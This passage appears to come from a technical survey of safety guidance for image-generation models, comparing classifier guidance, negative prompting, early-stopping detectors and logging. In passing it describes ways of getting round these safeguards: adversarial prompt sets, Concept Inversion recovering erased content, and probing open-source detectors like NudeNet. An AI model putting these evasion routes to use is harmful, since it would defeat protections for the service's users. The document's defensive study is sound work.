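Using the same detector for every method does not cancel out these errors, because different methods produce different kinds of images. Suppose a detector flags 80% of harmful images. Method A leaves 10% of its images harmful and turns the rest into clothed people, 20% of whom the detector wrongly flags. Method B leaves 20% harmful and turns the rest into meaningless blotches, 2% of which the detector wrongly flags. The measured rates of harmful images are 26% for A and 17.6% for B. B looks safer, although it produces twice as many harmful images and ruins the rest.

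RECE, which edits the model's weights, had a similar result in the ASCG tests. On Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet flagged only 11.4% of its images. Qwen3-VL found none that were fully nude, but rated 45.6% of them irrelevant. In their paper on example-based guidance, Kil and colleagues report that NudeNet and Q16 frequently classify the noise left by a failed generation as safe. The usual quality measures would not reveal this problem, because researchers compute them on harmless captions, where the method may work normally.

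A tester can correct for much of this by labelling a random sample of each method's images by hand and then estimating the detector's misses and false alarms separately for each method. A stricter definition of failure also helps. *VisualErase* counts an attack as successful only if the image shows recognisable explicit anatomy. On a set of 83 images, its rule found 15 of the 19 successful attacks and raised no false alarms.

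Some classifier-guided results still hold when a different model judges the outputs. *CGCE* (2025) describes a method that uses a classifier to remove concepts, and rechecks its nudity results with GPT-4o mini. In that check, the method had the lowest unsafe rate of all those compared on four of five prompt sets.

### How classifier guidance compares with negative prompting

For nudity, the published evidence does not show whether STG or fixed negative prompting is better. Na and colleagues evaluate STG more thoroughly, with several settings, repeated runs and a second detector. Choi and colleagues describe negative prompting more concretely and test it on more prompt sets. A decisive test would combine the two evaluations, comparing STG at its published settings with negative prompting that uses the shorter list and an adjustable strength.

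For violent content, the evidence favours classifier guidance. STG beat negative prompting when both used the same words. The rerun did not test STG on violence, so it does not contradict this result. In the rerun, 63–76% of attacks succeeded against fixed negative prompting, as measured by Q16. DNG reduced this to 35–40%, and CRG to 25–30%.

These results don't support classifier guidance in general, because SDG damaged harmless images more than negative prompting did and ASCG leaves a lot of partial nudity.

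Classifier guidance currently looks weaker on nudity than CRG, the best adaptive form of negative prompting. CRG beat STG on all the nudity sets in the only direct comparison. In the timing test run by STG's developers, STG's best result was 8% of Ring-A-Bell attacks succeeding. CRG's rate was 1% to 2%, although the different cut-offs favour CRG. CRG also needs no gradient. It took 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 3.2 for both negative prompting and the unguided model. The CRG results come from its developers, so they need the same kind of outside check that STG received.

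However, adaptive methods do not always beat fixed ones. In the same rerun, SLD's maximum setting let through 68% to 80% of Ring-A-Bell attacks, about four times as many as fixed negative prompting, and DNG did no better than fixed negative prompting on that set. CRG's advantage on harmless images also nearly disappeared on newer models. On SDXL, its FID was 44.77, versus 44.81 for negative prompting, though it still reduced the success rate of P4D attacks from 20.5% to 6.0%.

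## Fitting guidance into a complete safety system

Guidance lets an operator (whoever runs the image service) answer a risky request with an acceptable picture instead of a refusal. The operator can also change what counts as harm without retraining the model. But guidance lets some harmful images through, so the operator needs other safeguards and has to check that they work well with guidance.

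### Several harms at once

Most services have to prevent more than one kind of harm. *When Safety Collides* reports that listing every harm in one negative prompt, the obvious approach, can remove much of the protection. The researchers ran Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with different parts of SLD's 20-term list, using 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts. They used NudeNet to classify the images from the sexual prompts and Q16 to classify those from the violent ones.

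| Terms in the negative prompt | Harmful images, sexual prompts | Harmful images, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

SLD nearly eliminated nudity when given only the sexual terms, but with the full list almost half the images were still harmful. The hate terms seemed to make results on sexual prompts slightly worse, though they made almost no difference on Stable Diffusion 3.

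To find the cause, the researchers compared the directions in which the categories push the sample. Some directions overlapped and others were opposed, and these relationships changed during denoising. Opposing pushes partly cancel when SLD combines them. Cancellation may not be the whole explanation, because SLD encodes its list as a single text, and the text encoder may represent a long list poorly. The wording of the list also matters. With 42 more specific terms covering all seven categories, *When Safety Collides* reports a harmful rate of 25.8% on the sexual prompts instead of 48.8%.

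The proposed remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), applies one category at a time. At each step, it computes a direction for each harm category i and another for the user's prompt:

g_i = ε(x_t, c_i) − ε(x_t)

g_p = ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)

Here c_i is the embedding of that category's terms. CASG picks the category whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to g_p and runs SLD with only that category's terms. The choice can change from step to step. With SAFREE, CASG instead picks the category that accounts for most of the prompt embedding. That choice depends only on the prompt, so it can't respond to changes during denoising.

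On 3,443 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, CASG lowered SLD's harmful rate from 25.2% to 9.8%, but SAFREE's only from 41.5% to 37.5%. On three other prompt sets, it lowered SLD's rate by 2.5 to 5.9 percentage points. FID on everyday captions hardly changed. Much of SLD's improvement on T2VSafetyBench may come from correcting a poor choice of terms, since replacing those terms with synonyms lowered its rate to 14.8% without CASG. Using CASG with the synonyms lowered the rate further, to 10.6%.

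*When Safety Collides* doesn't test summed harm scores, but they can conflict too, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Suppose an image has two adjustable features, and the gradient is (1, 0) for the nudity score and (−2, 1) for the violence score. Their sum has the gradient (−1, 1), so a step of 0.1 against it changes the features by (0.1, −0.1). This lowers the violence score by 0.3 but raises the nudity score by 0.1. A sampler that monitors only the total would not detect the increase in the nudity score.

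The problem should be less common with detectors than with negative prompts. A detector that finds nothing usually contributes no gradient, whereas a negative prompt pushes away from every harm on its list, whether or not the image contains it. CLIP similarity always has a gradient, so adding up seven CLIP scores could cause the same problem. A developer can reduce the risk by setting a threshold for each harm and adding up only the scores above their thresholds. If two of those scores still conflict, the sampler can first correct the one furthest above its threshold.

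### Guiding a retrained model

Adding guidance to a retrained model may do little to catch the harmful content it still produces. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They added SLD or SAFREE to DUO, a retrained version of Stable Diffusion, and found that this often helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

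Their explanation is that retraining makes the negative prompt ineffective. SLD subtracts the model's own prediction for words such as "nudity". After retraining, the model no longer generates nudity from those words, so subtracting the prediction removes little. The model can still generate nudity from other embeddings, including those of adversarial prompts.

To fix this, they adapted an attack called Concept Inversion. They collected harmful images from the original model (77 for nudity and 150 for violence) and searched for an embedding that made the retrained model reproduce them. This took about 15 minutes per model on one consumer graphics card. They then used the learned embedding in place of the negative prompt.

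The table shows the defence success rate, followed by prior preservation. The setting β controls how closely DUO stays to the original model, so lower values mean stronger retraining.

| Prompts | β | DUO alone | With SLD | With SLD and the learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 500 | 0.93 / 0.70 | 0.94 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.56 |
| Nudity | 1,000 | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 0.63 |
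| Nudity | 2,000 | 0.44 / 0.80 | 0.48 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.71 |
| Violence | 500 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.42 |
| Violence | 1,000 | 0.61 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.88 / 0.69 |
| Violence | 2,000 | 0.19 / 0.92 | 0.58 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.79 |

The paper's title is too strong, because ordinary SLD raised the most lightly retrained model's defence success rate on violence from 0.19 to 0.58. The learned embedding raised safety in every row of the table, but it also changed the images more. For nudity, adding it to DUO at β = 2,000 gave almost the same result as DUO alone at β = 500, so stronger retraining would have worked about as well. The embedding was more useful against violence, where DUO alone never exceeded a defence success rate of 0.75.

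Retraining that breaks negative prompts doesn't break score-based guidance in the same way, because the harm score comes from a separate model that isn't retrained. Na and colleagues added Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG) to several versions of DUO and tested them on violence, using both Ring-A-Bell prompts and Concept Inversion attacks. STG did better than the other guidance methods they added to DUO. They report this combination only for violence, and several researchers worked on both the STG and DUO papers. An operator who combines the two methods should recalibrate the threshold on the retrained model, since its images will have different harm scores.

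### Using the safety score in training

A developer can also use a safety score to retrain the model. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, generate several images for each prompt, score them, and adjust the model to favour those that score above the group's average. The score is the similarity between the image and the prompt in a CLIP-style model. For an unsafe prompt, this would reward harmful images, so they first move the prompt's vector z in a "safe" direction v:

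z′ = (z + αv) / ‖z + αv‖

The direction v runs from the average vector of some unsafe descriptions to the average vector of some safe ones, and α sets the strength. Suppose v is (1, 0), α is 1 and an unsafe prompt has the vector (−0.6, 0.8). The new target is about (0.45, 0.89), so an image that matches the original prompt exactly scores 0.45 instead of 1, while a safer image of the same subject, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.98 instead of 0.28.

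Training lowered the share of inappropriate images from 48.9% to 18.07% and the number of nudity detections from 646 to 15. The score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, rose from 42.08% to 47.83%, perhaps partly because the training included prompts in GenEval's style.

Fine-tuning does not slow image generation, and it needs only the score's value, not its gradient. However, changing the definition of harm requires retraining, and the model can learn to produce images that score well only because of flaws in the scorer. Because 18% of images are still inappropriate, the operator would also need safeguards during or after sampling.

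*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small network that estimates the harm score from the clean latent, so training doesn't have to decode each latent. A similar network could reduce the compute needed for guidance, because the gradient wouldn't have to pass through the decoder.

### Stopping instead of steering

A detector can also stop generation partway through. In *FlowGuard*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built one that works with many image generators. For each generator, they fit a linear map that turns the latent into a small picture. This can take as few as 100 examples. A filter removes fine detail, which is mostly noise at this stage, and a classifier shared across generators scores the result. They trained the classifier on nearly finished images first and then on noisier ones.

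At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard's F1 score was 0.86 to 0.90 on the five generators used in training and 0.74 to 0.88 on four others. It missed about a third of the harmful images from two of those four, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The ordinary Falcons.ai detector was useless at this step because it flagged every image.

These scores come from a test in which about half the images were harmful. On Stable Diffusion 3, FlowGuard caught 88% of harmful images, and its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless ones. If only 1% of a service's images were harmful, FlowGuard would stop 88 harmful images and about 790 harmless ones out of every 10,000. The number of false alarms would probably be lower in practice, because the test's harmless images came from risky prompts, but an operator should measure it on ordinary traffic.

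Yang and colleagues report that the linear map cut decoding time from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds and peak memory by more than 97%. The usual time saving is probably smaller, because an entire correction for four images took only 1.35 seconds in the timings for DATE, the method STG is based on.

Other detectors use the denoiser's internal signals instead of a picture. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) describes a detector that can find unsafe content while the image still looks like static. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) uses activations that classifier-free guidance already computes with and without the prompt, so its detector can be very small.

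*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines stopping with steering. A small classifier grades each prompt from its embedding. The system blocks the most dangerous prompts, edits the embeddings of risky ones and leaves the others alone. About halfway through generation, a detector checks the clean estimate, and the system stops generating if the estimate looks harmful. This detector's average F1 score was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points below that of a detector for finished images, and stopping an image early saved 50% to 56% of its denoising steps.

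Editing alone made only 30% to 68% of the images safe, depending on the generator, for risky prompts that had originally given unsafe images. With all three parts, 97.9% to 98.8% of requests ended safely, about the same as with ordinary filters on the prompt and the finished image. InGuard's main benefit was for harmless requests. It blocked or noticeably altered 2.6% to 4.5% of them, while the ordinary filters blocked 9.3% to 10.6%. Wang and colleagues count a refusal as a safe result, and they didn't measure the total running time.

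InGuard edits the prompt before generation, but an operator could use STG or another form of guidance for the steering:

1. A prompt classifier blocks requests that the operator would refuse whatever the image looked like.
2. Guidance corrects the remaining images when their harm score exceeds the threshold.
3. A different detector checks the clean estimate after guidance has had time to work, and stops images that are still harmful.
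4. An output filter checks the finished image, because harm can appear after the last check.

The detector in the third step should be a different model from the one that supplies the guidance gradient, because guidance can lower that model's harm score while the image remains harmful. The detector also needs a higher threshold than guidance does, or it will stop images that guidance could still have fixed.

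### When to refuse

Altering an image makes sense when the harm is incidental to the request. If someone asks for a portrait and the model adds nudity, changing the image to a clothed portrait gives the person what they wanted. Many I2P prompts are like this.

Refusal is better than guidance when the user is asking for the harmful content itself. In Wang and colleagues' examples, InGuard turned gory scenes into harmless ones, such as a medical setting, and replaced or removed cartoon characters that the policy prohibited. Someone who asks for SpongeBob and gets a different character may think the model has failed and keep trying. A short refusal would explain the problem and use less computation.

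Unannounced changes are also risky when people rely on an image's accuracy. A teaching picture of a wound is misleading if guidance removes the wound. The operator should either refuse such requests or say that a safety system changed the image. *When Safety Collides* argues that changing the content is acceptable when the input is malicious, but this doesn't justify unannounced changes to harmless requests that trigger guidance by mistake.

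### Who controls the safeguard

Guidance is part of the sampling software, so anyone with the model's weights can run the model without it. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) also points out that training-free methods leave the harmful knowledge in the model. Guidance therefore suits a hosted service, where users can send prompts but can't change the software. Developers who release their weights need to filter the training data or retrain the model, though retraining isn't permanent protection. Without changing the weights, Concept Inversion can recover harmful images from a model retrained with DUO.

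Attackers can also target the scoring model. NudeNet is open-source, so they can run their own copy and search for prompts whose images it misses. Someone with access to the operator's system could replace the detector or raise its threshold, and the service would appear to work normally. Na and colleagues recommend stricter control over access to scoring models and guidance. An operator can also fine-tune a private version of a public detector, though attacks on the public version may still work against it.

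Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. InGuard's test set treats Doraemon and Elsa as restricted characters but allows Luffy and Conan, which are also under copyright. Unsafe Diffusion, one of the prompt sets in *When Safety Collides*, includes political content among its harmful categories. An operator who copied that definition could suppress political cartoons. Yang and colleagues note that, even for sexual content, people and automatic labellers may disagree about borderline images. The operator should write down the policy, name the person responsible for it, and give users a way to appeal.

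### What to log

For each request, the operator should record:

- the versions of the generator, scoring model and sampling software
- the threshold, guidance strength and guided steps
- the harm score for each category at every scored step
- the number of corrections and, for STG, how far the prompt embedding moved
- the result: unchanged, altered, stopped or blocked
- the similarity between the finished image and the user's original prompt
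- any complaint or human judgement about the image

Prompts can contain private information, so the operator should limit who can read these logs and how long the service keeps them.

The operator can't tell from live traffic alone whether the safeguard has changed, because users' requests change too. The operator should also run a fixed set of harmless and harmful prompts every day, with the same starting noise. For example, if guidance normally corrects 5% of the images from 1,000 harmless prompts and that rate rises to 7%, changes in users' requests can't be the cause. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, even a small change points to the software, the models or the hardware.

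Human reviewers should see a random sample of images with low harm scores as well as the flagged ones. If 1% of the low-scoring images are harmful, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one harmful image.

| Sign of failure | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance corrects more images from harmless prompts | A new model or detector version; a threshold that no longer suits the score | Compare score distributions before and after the change, then recalibrate |
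| People judge low-scoring images harmful | A harm the score doesn't cover; an attack on the detector; guidance that fools the detector | Score the images with another detector and compare them with unguided versions |
| Images drift from harmless prompts | Corrections that are too strong or too frequent; an embedding that has moved too far | Lower the strength or limit the total change to the embedding |
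| One harm score rises as another falls | Conflicting gradients | Correct one category at a time |
| Corrections suddenly stop on the harmful test prompts | Disabled guidance; a broken gradient; a changed threshold | Stop serving images until the test prompts trigger corrections again |
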